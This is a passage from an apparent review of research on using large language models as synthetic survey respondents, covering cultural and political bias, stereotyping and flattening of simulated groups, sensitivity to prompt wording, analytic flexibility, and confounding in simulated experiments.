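Later models show a similar lean. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and found that the answers of all five resembled the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), telling the models which culture to answer for brought their answers closer to that culture's values in over 70 percent of the countries in that study. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) questioned a model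 in several languages about civic and moral issues, and its answers again fit WEIRD countries best. One exception, cited in *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), is a test on a different values questionnaire in which GPT-4's answers were closer to Chinese values than to American or Arab ones.

The effect of the prompt's language is less consistent. *Measuring the Machine* lists a study in which prompting in Arabic or English brought models closer to the culture that mainly uses that language, contrary to what Durmus and colleagues found. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), changing the language shifted a model's political position, but a gap between two languages on one topic could narrow or reverse on another. The researchers also grouped 16 languages by these shifts, and the groups typically matched a well-known division of the world into civilizations little better than chance. Across 330 versions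 of the analysis, the median was 0.03 on an index where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

### Elections and the training cutoff

Von der Heyde and colleagues tested whether Argyle and colleagues' success with American voters would carry over to Germany, which has six main parties. They built personas from respondents to Germany's 2017 election study, using demographics, party attachment and views on issues such as immigration, and had GPT-3.5 predict each person's vote. The model overestimated support for the Greens and the Left party. It captured the choices of typical voters, such as those attached to a party, but missed the mix of considerations that influences other people. The researchers suspect that online debate often reduces politics to two camps, and that models may apply American political divisions to other countries. Germans may also vote tactically,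 for reasons they never post about.

Newer models also lean left when they vote without a detailed persona. In *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the models that chose the left in a simulated German election. With personas, though, simulations of multiparty elections can come close to the real result. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election with profiles of 3,880 survey respondents. Argyle and colleagues' task had been easier because their profiles included party attachment, which these left out. Four OpenAI models estimated how likely each person was to vote and to choose each party. The researchers multiplied the two probabilities and added up the results, so one person could count as 0.3 of a vote for one party and 0.2 for another. The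 best models' estimates differed from the parties' real shares by about 2.5 percentage points on average, an error in the range of late pre-election polls.

These models had a large advantage over the pollsters, because their training text ran until October 2023 or June 2024 and could include the result. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly for the election result, its average error was 0.5 points. The simulation may therefore owe some of its accuracy to memory of the outcome, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would forecast. Neruda and colleagues make the narrower claim that the personas reveal which parties draw on the same kinds of voter. They also call elections an easy case, because news reports constantly link votes to age, education and region.

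The cutoff causes the opposite problem with recent opinion, since a model's training data contains nothing about later scandals or price rises. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, tested models on a Chilean survey from August and September 2024. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, one of the four models in the main comparison, so the survey results could not have been in its training data. The researchers simulated 1,482 real respondents with four models and two kinds of persona prompt, and counted each of 16 questions separately, which produced 189,696 synthetic profiles.

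Results varied widely between questions. On trust in institutions such as the police, the courts and the Catholic Church, accuracy exceeded 0.90 in the best cases. Results were worse in an initial test on the state of the economy, possibly because trust changes slowly, so older text remains a fair guide to it, while views of the economy follow recent events. Accuracy can also be high because most respondents gave the same answer, as with the votes of Black respondents in 2012. The researchers therefore also report the F1 score, which accounts for both false matches and missed ones and also exceeded 0.90 on trust.

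GPT-4o mini, the only model checked for differences between groups, did best for people aged 45 to 59. A model that just reproduced the views of young internet users would have done best for the youngest group. However, Chile is not a hard test of Western bias, because South American countries were already among the better matches in 2023.

### Consensus, disagreement and controversy

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, examined what tuning does across many kinds of question. Their benchmark, SimBench, combines 20 datasets of opinions, moral choices, economic decisions and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. It scores a model's predicted distribution of answers by

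S = 100 × (1 − TV(human, model) / TV(human, uniform))

where TV is total variation and "uniform" means an equal share for every option. In practice, the denominator is an average over each dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even spread of guesses scores about 0. Of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, and ten scored below zero.

The researchers compared 13 untuned models with tuned versions of the same models. They sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, using normalized entropy:

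H = −Σ p log p / log n

Here p is the share of people choosing an option and n is the number of options. The entropy H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with strong consensus. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94, and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76 to 24. If anything, the comparison favoured the tuned models, because the researchers had them estimate the percentages directly. As in Meister's work, this gave better results than using their internal probabilities, which the researchers did only for the untuned models.

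The two stages of training have different goals. Pre-training penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to something people do write, so it preserves minority answers. Preference tuning rewards the responses that raters like best. In its standard form, the ideal result is

tuned probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the original. Suppose a model splits 60 to 40 between two answers, the first earns a reward one unit higher, and β is 0.5. The tuned split is then about 92 to 8. Tuning is still worthwhile on average, because it also makes models better at following the instruction to simulate people. Hu and colleagues estimate this benefit at 6.5 points and the cost of the narrower answers at 1.7.

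Models did particularly badly on a test of willingness to manipulate others, on belief in conspiracy theories and on ratings of jokes, often scoring worse than an even spread of guesses. Hu and colleagues suspect that tuning against harmful content suppresses such answers, but it does not always do so. GPT-4.1 scored an exceptional 61.9 for simulating people's answers on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. When the researchers asked five leading models to simulate specific groups rather than everyone, scores fell most for groups defined by religious practice, by 9.9 points, compared with 1.2 for gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so the usual loss is probably smaller. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found the same weakness with frequent worshippers in much older models.

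Tuning to avoid controversy can also produce evasive answers. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model the question about sex outside marriage, it gave "depends on the situation" a probability of 67 percent. Models rarely refused to answer Santurkar and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but in the simulated European elections GPT-4o refused more often when given a persona.

In experiments that varied the gender, race or religion of a person in a short description, people usually rated members of marginalized groups lower, while tuned models often favored them, according to *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026). The researchers think the models are giving socially acceptable answers prompted by words such as "trans", rather than favoring these groups in general. A study of discrimination that used such models in place of people could miss the prejudice it set out to measure.

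### Social bias or machine bias

Most of these findings support what *Synthetic social data* (2025) calls the social bias hypothesis, the view that models mainly reflect the perspectives of dominant social groups. Boelaert and colleagues reject this hypothesis in *Machine Bias* (2025), though they agree that models cannot replace people in opinion research. They found strong bias and low variance on each topic, but the direction of the bias varied at random between topics. They call this pattern machine bias, because no social group holds that combination of views.

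An invented example shows why the difference matters. Two models answer questions on five topics. Their errors are in percentage points, and a plus sign means that the simulated answers are more liberal than the public's.

| | Taxes | Abortion | Immigration | Religion | Climate | Average size of error | After subtracting the model's average lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | +12 | +10 | +11 | +9 | +13 | 11 | 1.2 |
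| Machine bias | +20 | −10 | +15 | −5 | +5 | 11 | 10 |

Both models are off by 11 points on average. Overall, the first leans liberal by 11 points and the second by 5. Subtracting that lean removes nearly all of the first model's error but little of the second's. A study that only averages over many questions could detect the lean in both models without showing whether subtracting it would correct most of the error.

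The German vote cannot settle the dispute, because a lean towards the Greens and the Left is an error on a single topic. Models from several companies err in the same direction, which is better evidence of a social bias because unrelated random errors would not agree so well. Studies of different models also repeatedly find that the match between models' and people's answers declines with distance from the United States, which is also better evidence of a social bias than the German vote.

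Other results in the same studies support the machine bias explanation. Santurkar and colleagues measured how often the group that a model matched best overall was also its best match on a single topic. Across demographic traits, the figure ranged from 39 to 62 percent for the nine models. That is well above the roughly 20 percent expected by chance for a trait with five categories, but far from consistent. For example, text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals overall but closer to conservatives on religion. Atari and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, though closest to Western countries, was an outlier from every human population on some dimensions of the World Values Survey. The reversals in *Clash of Languages* are also evidence against a fixed lean.

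Some apparent matches between a model and a social group may not reflect opinions. Suppose one group splits 55 to 45 on a question and another splits 80 to 20. A model that answers at random will be 5 points from the first group and 30 from the second, so it will seem to represent the first. Dominguez-Olmedo, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found this pattern in 39 models. The more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models seemed to match it, whatever text the models had learned from. This weakens the claim that untuned models represent the views of people on low incomes. But random answering is a poor explanation of the results for text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the options in different orders.

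The evidence best fits a moderate lean toward the views of rich, Western and, in politics, left-of-centre people, combined with large errors on individual topics that the lean does not explain. The two problems need different remedies. Atari and colleagues want developers to diversify both the training text and the raters, which should help to the extent that missing views cause the error. Qi and colleagues add that developers would have to disclose more about training before anyone could trace the cause. Neither step would remove errors that don't favour any group's views. To correct those, a researcher needs human answers on the topic under study, because a correction estimated from questions about immigration may make the answers about pensions worse.

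## How simulated groups become stereotyped and too uniform

More diverse training text helps a simulation only if a persona prompt gets the model to draw on what the group's own members wrote. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants* that it often does not. They say this results in misportrayal, where the model answers as outsiders imagine the group would, and flattening, where the group's members seem more alike than they are.

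### From a label to a stereotype

A blind woman who writes online about immigration has little reason to mention that she is blind. People use words such as "blind" mainly when writing about blindness, and Wang and colleagues argue that outsiders write at least as much of this text as blind people do. A model prompted to speak as a person with impaired vision therefore draws more on writing about such people than on writing by them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not measure who wrote the training text.

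If 60 percent of a group favors a policy but every simulated member gives the most likely answer, simulated support will be 100 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute this uniformity to the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting more likely text. But pre-training tends to preserve minority answers, so preference tuning probably reduces variety more. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that simulating one respondent at a time often produces little or no variation.

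A short persona prompt also gives the model only a label to represent a whole person. A real participant with impaired vision may be a nurse, a Catholic and a grandmother, and any of these might affect her views on immigration more than her eyesight does. Wang and colleagues call this use of labels essentializing, which means treating an identity as a fixed trait that explains what its members think.

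### Members and outsiders

To test for misportrayal, Wang and colleagues collected two sets of human answers for each identity, one from members of the group and one from outsiders imitating them. They recruited 3,200 participants in the United States, 100 members and 100 outsiders for each of 16 identities:

- Black, White and Asian people
- women, men and non-binary people
- Black women, Black men, White women and White men
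- Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z
- people with ADD or ADHD, people with impaired vision and people without disabilities

In the summer of 2023, researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. Each model answered each question 100 times for every identity.

Participants and models answered questions in their own words. One was about what it is like to be a member of the group in America today, and two were about political topics on which the groups differ, such as health care or gun regulation. For race and gender, they also did small labeling tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive. The researchers deleted phrases that revealed the identity and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then checked whether the models' answers were closer to those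 of group members or outsiders. With six measures of closeness and four models, they made 24 comparisons per question for each persona.

On the question about life in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, this happened in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women, and only 15 for White people. The labeling tasks showed no such effect. The researchers suspect that misportrayal is worst for groups that others discuss more than the members do. White Americans seldom mention their own race, and other people often debate non-binary people.

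For many identities, the answers of members and outsiders did not differ significantly, so a model whose answers are closer to those of outsiders may be making only a small error. Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers checked some of the answers and flagged 8 of the 100 outsiders who imitated women, but none of the women. For non-binary people, the researcher flagged 6 outsiders and 2 members. Chatbot use could make models seem to misportray groups more than they do, especially on measures that compare a model's answer only with the nearest human one, because a few machine-written answers could often be the nearest. Measures that average over all the human answers are less affected.

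The evidence for flattening is stronger. The models' answers varied less than real group members' answers for nearly every model, identity and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three of them. When answering as non-binary people, the models often complained that others ignored their pronouns. One real participant used both "he" and "they", and another described confusion about who counts as non-binary. Wizard Vicuna's answers were also too uniform, even though its developers had removed moralizing examples from its training data, so tuning against offensive content cannot be the only cause.

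### Why the history of a group matters

Wang and colleagues judge the harm of these errors by each group's history. Other people have often spoken for disabled people. For example, caretakers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people asked for accommodation and less stigma. Researchers have blindfolded sighted volunteers to learn about blindness, although blindfolded people do not behave as blind people do. A model that answers like an outsider continues this practice of speaking for disabled people, at a much larger scale.

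Flattening especially harms groups that others have long portrayed as all alike, such as Black Americans. Treating women as a single group has also hidden differences between the experiences of Black and White women. On this view, the harm an error does depends on more than its size. The models misportrayed White people most consistently on the question about life in America, but White Americans have rarely had others speak for them.

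The harm also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues object most to simulated answers about what it is like to belong to a group, because the truth of those answers depends on a member's experience. They are more accepting of simulation for labeling data, where they found little misportrayal, and for pilot studies that researchers will follow up with human participants.

### What the remedies achieved

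Online text more often gives its author's name than their race, so Wang and colleagues tried replacing "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This generally brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those of real people in those groups, except in Llama 2's answers for Black men. The change helped less for White men and women. A name can't show that someone is blind or non-binary, so this remedy can't work for two of the groups that the models misportrayed most.

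The researchers tried to reduce flattening by raising GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.4, its vocabulary became more varied than people's, but only because the text had turned into nonsense. Its responses still varied less than people's on the three measures of variety in meaning. The researchers also tried reminding the model that being a Black woman "is only one part of your identity", but this made little difference in a check on a single question about vacations.

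Some researchers include identities in prompts only to get a wider range of ideas, for example about how a product could fail. Wang and colleagues got at least as wide a range without naming a race, gender, age or disability, so using demographic labels for this purpose risks stereotyping without adding variety. They instead used personality types, star signs and random personas, such as a person with a cat named George. The random personas usually gave the widest range, partly because the answers repeated details from the prompt.

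### Caricature and exaggerated divisions

In an earlier study, *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) measured how much a persona dominates a simulated answer. They define a caricature as a simulation that both sets the persona apart and exaggerates its distinguishing traits. For each combination of persona and topic, they used GPT-4 to generate two comparison sets, one in which an unspecified "person" discussed the topic and one in which the persona wrote with no topic given. A simulation met the first condition if a classifier could distinguish it from the unspecified person's text. An exaggeration score measured the second, from 0 for text that resembles the unspecified person's comments on the topic to 1 for text that resembles what the persona writes without a topic.

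Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas in simulated forum posts and interviews. Non-binary, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas were among the most exaggerated in both settings. On "computers and electronics", for instance, a persona with no specified identity discussed the subject, while the non-binary persona turned to identity and activism. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than narrow ones, so the team advises researchers to ask specific questions.

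The score doesn't use human answers, so it cannot show whether real members of the group would also have brought up their identity. It can also miss stereotypes that fit the topic. For example, the persona of a woman scored low even though one of her comments was about how pleased she was with her new vacuum cleaner.

Simulated answers to multiple-choice and rating questions have a related problem. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) builds on a 2024 study in which James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as 7,530 real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES. Each persona rated its feelings toward parties and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). All the simulated averages fell within one standard deviation of the human ones, but this is a loose test because people's ratings vary widely. The errors were clearer within groups. Simulated Democrats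 liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, by 10 to 20 points. The simulated ratings also varied less than the human ones.

These errors would affect a political scientist's conclusions. Bisbee's team regressed the ratings on age, race, party and other traits, once with human data and once with simulated data. The two regressions differed significantly on 48 percent of the coefficients, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The lack of variation also made opinions look easier to measure than they are. A researcher who relied on ChatGPT to plan a survey to detect a change in hostility between the parties since 2012 would have concluded that 33 people were enough. The human data implied a sample nearly ten times as large.

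When simulated groups vary too little internally and differ too much from each other, group membership seems to explain far more of people's opinions than it does. In the earlier example of two groups with the same topline, membership accounts for 4 percent of the variance in the human answers and 64 percent in the simulated ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports gaps of this size in real surveys. Political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent in the simulated answers.

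Chen and colleagues tested two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and two Llama models on questions from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The models exaggerated differences between groups for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models did so at least as much as the smallest. Pew's researchers found the same kind of exaggeration in 2026, so newer models still have this problem.

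### People with more than one identity

Synthetic respondents seem most useful for small groups, because one wave of a major American survey panel may include only about 30 Black Republicans. Shor and colleagues tested models on 30 policy issues from a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 people. The models relied heavily on party and much less on other traits, and every model had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats.

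Shor and colleagues conclude that accuracy deteriorates for uncommon combinations such as Black Republicans. Their published breakdown, which covers only GPT-3.5, partly supports this. The model's estimates of support were off by an average of 27 points for the 121 Black Republicans and 29 points for White Republicans. However, it appears to have identified the majority position correctly on only half the issues for Black Republicans, compared with 83 percent for White Republicans. This could happen if opinion among Black Republicans is more evenly split, because an error of the same size would then change the predicted majority more often. The estimate for all respondents was off by only 10 points, so the large errors for both groups do not show in the overall figure.

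In a larger study, *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) first used 15 Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021 to examine how identities combine in real people. They found that the effects of two identities on a group's answers approximately add up. Suppose half the public supports a policy, with support 15 points higher among Black Americans and 20 points lower among Republicans. About 45 percent of Black Republicans should then support it, but a model that accounts only for party would predict 30 percent.

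To find out which identities a model had used, the researchers looked at its mistakes. If the model combined both identities, its mistakes should be roughly the sum of those it makes for Black people and for Republicans. If it used only one, its mistakes should resemble those for that identity alone. The single identity was the better match in 78 percent of cases for GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 79 percent for GPT-5.5. Because simulated answers are noisy, the researchers also calculated that GPT-4o mini would score 40 percent if it combined the identities perfectly and 84 percent if it dropped one every time.

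The models were only slightly better than chance at keeping the identity that mattered more to real people's answers. They tended to drop race and religion, the strongest influences in these surveys, and most of their small advantage over chance came from party affiliation. Telling a model to consider both identities or to reason step by step did not help.

This result may be compatible with Cheng's finding that GPT-4 caricatured several racial and ethnic groups, because the two studies measure different things. A persona's race may lead a model to use stereotyped language in open-ended comments but have little effect on its multiple-choice answers once the prompt also mentions a party. When GPT-4o mini was given a single identity, party and gender affected its answers nearly twice as much as they affect real people's, while race affected them about as much as it does in real people.

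Surveys also simplify identity. *Necessary for What?* (2026) notes that a questionnaire may record only the first ethnic origin a person mentions and only one religion. A model could match these categories and still miss how people with mixed backgrounds see themselves. The paper also tested models on questions from the same surveys as the earlier answers they were given. On new questions, those answers may be less useful, and the models may rely more on the demographic label.

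### Matching the answers without matching the people

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* compares whole respondents by treating each person's answers to 100 questions as a single point. Two people who answer nearly alike are close together. For every real respondent, the researchers found the distance to the nearest simulated one, and took the 95th percentile of these distances so that a few unusual people would not decide the result. They then divided by the same figure for the distance between each real person and the nearest other real person:

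respondent coverage gap = distance from humans to simulated respondents / distance among humans

A value of 1 means that the simulation covers the range of real people as well as another human sample would. A higher value means that it leaves some kinds of people out. The second metric, the off-support ratio, reverses the direction:

off-support ratio = distance from simulated respondents to humans / distance among humans

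The off-support ratio shows whether the simulation contains respondents unlike any real person. If eleven real people are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, each is 1 unit from a neighbor. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses the largest distance instead of the 95th percentile. If all the simulated respondents are at 5, the coverage gap is 5, because the real people at the ends are 5 units from the nearest simulated respondent. The off-support ratio is 0, because every simulated respondent is identical to a real person. The researchers call this pattern contraction. If all the simulated respondents are at 15, the coverage gap is 15, because the real person at 0 is 15 units away, and the off-support ratio is 5, because the nearest real person is at 10.

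The researchers simulated respondents to the 2024 ANES and the American part of the World Values Survey. They compared 100 simulated people with 100 real ones at a time, matched on up to eight traits. The table gives some of the ANES results. "Independent draws" are random answers with the right frequencies for each question but no connection between questions. The Gaussian copula also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions.

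| Source | Coverage gap | Coverage gap after correcting each question's answer shares | Off-support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.35 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Independent draws | 1.25 | – | 1.08 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.09 | – | 0.98 |
| Another human sample | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

On both surveys, all six language models in the main comparison covered real people less well than the independent draws did. The statistical methods had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same people they were trying to match. But even after the researchers corrected the language models' answer shares with the same human data, none did as well as the copula. This correction corrects how many simulated people give each answer but leaves the mismatched combinations of answers largely in place.

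Gemini and Llama produced respondents who clustered around typical people, a form of flattening that affects whole respondents. GPT-5.4 nano produced respondents whose answers were unlike any real person's. The researchers compare this with misportrayal, but the comparison is loose, because misportrayal reflects an outsider's idea of a group, and some real people may still hold that combination of views. Raising the temperature produced more odd respondents but barely changed the coverage gap, much as it had made GPT-4's answers incoherent before it made them diverse. More capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly did somewhat better, but none matched the copula.

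### When a group's average is enough

Defenders of simulation can reply that many studies need only an average. For example, a city estimating what share of residents would use a new bus route does not need realistic individuals. Wang and colleagues note that studies with more favorable results mostly looked at population averages, whereas their own study examined individual differences in open-ended answers.

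The reply is strongest for experiments. If a model overstates support for vaccination by 10 points both among people who read a message and among those who did not, the errors cancel and the estimated effect of the message is correct. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4 has predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, including unpublished ones. The review also cites work on economic field experiments, where models did well overall but predicted less well when gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved. In those areas, a stereotype may change how a persona reacts to the treatment, so the errors would not cancel.

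Outside experiments, flattening can distort the average, as in the group whose 60 percent support became 100 percent. Models can also get comparisons between groups wrong. Chen and colleagues used models to choose which group a campaign should target, a decision that depends only on group averages. The models picked the wrong group in about half of the American cases and most of the cross-cultural ones, even though their figures for whole populations were reasonably accurate. Their answers also showed divisions between groups that do not exist among real people.

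A simulated average is enough when the study needs only that average, or a difference between two averages, and someone has compared the model with real people from the same groups on similar questions. It is not enough to estimate how many people disagree with their group, or how large a sample a survey will need. Cheng and colleagues add that averages can hide minority opinions, even in studies that did not set out to examine those opinions. A bus route with 70 percent support may be useless to the wheelchair users among the other 30 percent, and a panel of near-identical simulated residents would be unlikely to mention the problem.

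## How prompt wording and researchers' choices change the result

Even when a study needs only an average, that average comes from a particular prompt and model. Simulated support for the bus route may change if the researcher reorders the answer options or switches models, although the residents and the proposal are the same.

### The order and labels of the options

In a study first published in 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, to 43 language models without a persona prompt. The questions asked for facts, such as the respondent's sex or whether the respondent had given birth in the past year. Each option followed a letter, and the team repeated every question with the options in many different orders. A model that ignored the letters would choose A in 1/k of cases, where k is the number of options, so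 the team defined

A-bias = P(model chooses "A") − 1/k

Every model had a substantial A-bias, meaning that it favored whichever answer was labeled A, and the smaller models tended to give the same letter every time. If a model chooses A 70 percent of the time whatever A stands for, the simulated population is 70 percent male when "male" comes first and 70 percent female when "female" comes first. Averaging over both orders gives 50 percent, which happens to be about right. But it also gives 50 percent for the question about giving birth, to which nearly everyone answers no.

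The real models behaved much like this. After averaging over the orders of the answer options, the untuned models split their answers almost evenly on every question. The tuned models varied more from question to question but generally came no closer to the census. Even GPT-4, which matched the census best, was closer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Randomizing the order therefore removes the preference for a letter, but the remaining answers may contain little information about people.

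A persona prompt gives the model more information, but the order of the answer options and of the facts in the persona can still change the result. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale for Phi-3 mini moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The researchers suspect that the model's small size contributed to this shift. When Shor and colleagues shuffled the facts in the persona for GPT-3.5, estimates of public support for one abortion policy varied by 20 points.

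Some changes in wording make little difference. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) gave models half of each person's answers and had them predict the rest. Four versions of an instruction to act as a "consistent survey respondent" produced similar results. A fifth instruction, which told the models to contradict the earlier answers, pushed agreement with the real people below chance, so the models were not simply ignoring the instruction. The wording may have had less influence because the models already had half of each person's answers, but the four versions were also very alike.

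The researcher also has to choose how to read the model's answer. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites evidence that a model's most probable first token often does not match the answer it writes out in full. Two teams using the same model and prompt could therefore record different opinions.

### Response biases in people and models

People are also sensitive to question wording, so some sensitivity in a model might make a simulation more realistic. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models react to the same changes as people do. They altered Pew survey questions in five ways that earlier research had found to influence people.

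| Change to the question | Usual effect on people |
|---|---|
| Asking whether they agree with a statement | They agree more often |
| Replacing "not allowed" with "forbidden" | Their answers change, though the meaning does not |
| Reversing a written list of options | They favor whatever is now near the top |
| Adding "don't know" to a scale with a middle option | Fewer choose the middle |
| Removing the middle option | More choose the mild options on either side |

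The researchers also made three kinds of spelling change that should not affect people's answers, such as swapping letters inside a word. Nine models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2, answered each version of each question 50 times.

No model showed all five human biases, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to some of the misspellings. The largest untuned Llama 2 model was the most humanlike, but misspellings still changed its answers to the questions for three of the five biases. Preference tuning generally made the Llama models less sensitive to the changes that influence people and more sensitive to the misspellings. How well a model matched human opinions also did not predict whether it would react to wording as people do.

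The team compared the models' answers with trends from earlier human studies and did not put the altered questions to new participants. The models are also old. But the result matters for pretesting, which is otherwise the safest use of synthetic respondents. A model may identify a confusing sentence yet predict poorly whether the word "forbidden" will lower support in the real survey.

### Many defensible set-ups

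A researcher running a simulation must choose a model, a temperature, a persona format and a way of presenting the questions, often without a strong reason to prefer one option. Psychologists call this freedom analytic flexibility. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much it can change the result.

The first of two studies used data from 85 people who had rated their gut feelings toward Black and White Americans and answered questions about whether people generally get what they deserve. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways, combining nine models at different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort with three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions. The correlation between the two attitudes was 0.26 in the human data and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. The table shows results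 for GPT-3.5 with detailed personas and one question at a time, where only the temperature changes.

| Source | Correlation between the two attitudes |
|---|---|
| Real people | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 0 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 0.5 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 1 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 1.5 | −0.18 |

A researcher could defend a temperature of either 1 or 0.5, and so could report the result at 1 if they expected the attitudes to go together, or at 0.5 if they expected no connection.

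Some of the variation is chance, because a correlation among 85 people has a standard error of about 0.11. But the results had a standard deviation of 0.37 even among set-ups with a temperature of zero, a setting that nearly eliminates randomness in the answers. The small sample makes it hard to say which set-up was best. When Cummins split the real people in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as the simulated correlations differed from the human ones.

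The second study repeated the mock interviews of Argyle and colleagues with 500 of the ANES respondents and 66 set-ups. Cummins measured how strongly each pair of questions was related in the human data and in the simulated data, then correlated the two sets of results. Argyle's original GPT-3 answers scored 0.72 on this test. The new set-ups ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so both critics and enthusiasts could find support in the same data. Thirteen set-ups produced too few usable answers to score, mostly because models refused to guess a person's race, gender or age.

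A researcher also could not safely copy the best set-up from one study to another. GPT-3.5 with full profiles and a temperature of 1.5 did best in the second study, but in the first it ranked in the bottom third at reproducing the link between the two attitudes. Set-ups that ranked individuals more accurately on the fairness questions tended to be worse at estimating that link. Newer models were not consistently better.

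Researchers can try several analyses on human data, but with a language model they can also quickly generate a new sample for each set-up they try. If there is no real effect and each set-up has a 5 percent chance of producing a significant result, the chance of at least one significant result from 20 independent set-ups is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Set-ups that share a model are not fully independent, so the real figure may be lower, but it is still far above 5 percent.

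Some findings hold when the set-up changes. Chen and colleagues, for example, found exaggerated differences between groups in all four of their models and on both surveys, so this result is unlikely to be due to one particular prompt.

### When changing the treatment changes the person

In an experiment with people, researchers assign treatments at random so that the people in each condition are alike on average before the experiment begins. A synthetic respondent does not exist before the prompt, and the model fills in any details the prompt leaves out. If the prompt includes the treatment, the treatment can influence those details.

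Suppose a company wants to know what will happen if it raises the price of a pack of cola from $8 to $12. Half of its customers use discount shops and half use upscale shops, where people care less about price. The prompt gives the price but not the shop. In the model's training text, low prices go with discount shops and high prices with upscale ones, so the model simulates a discount-shop customer 80 percent of the time at $8 and an upscale-shop customer 80 percent of the time at $12.

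| | Buy at $8 | Buy at $12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers in discount shops | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Customers in upscale shops | 90% | 60% | −30 points |
| Real experiment, half in each shop | 75% | 40% | −35 points |
| Simulation | 66% | 52% | −14 points |

The model is right about both kinds of customer but wrong about the effect of the price. For every 100 customers, the increase would really cut revenue from $600 to $480, while the simulation predicts a rise from $528 to $624. Statisticians call this confounding, because the shop changes along with the price. The company wants the first of these sums, taken over both kinds of shop, and the simulation gives it the second:

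real effect: Σ P(buy | price, shop) × P(shop)

simulation: Σ P(buy | price, shop) × P(shop | price)

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the usual amount. When they raised a product's price in the prompt, GPT-4o mini also filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase and for a competing brand. Simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell, whereas among about 1,000 Americans who answered similar questions, fewer chose to buy as prices rose.

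Adding demographic details to the prompt helped, but a detail in the prompt also attracts attention that a real shopper might not give it. When the researchers fixed the competing brand's price at $8.26, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than that and refused it if it cost more. In another test, the prompt contained 14 demographic facts about each person. Adding a score for how freely the person spends money cut the average error from 23 to 10 points, but adding ten more traits, such as financial literacy and attitudes to the environment, raised it to 20.

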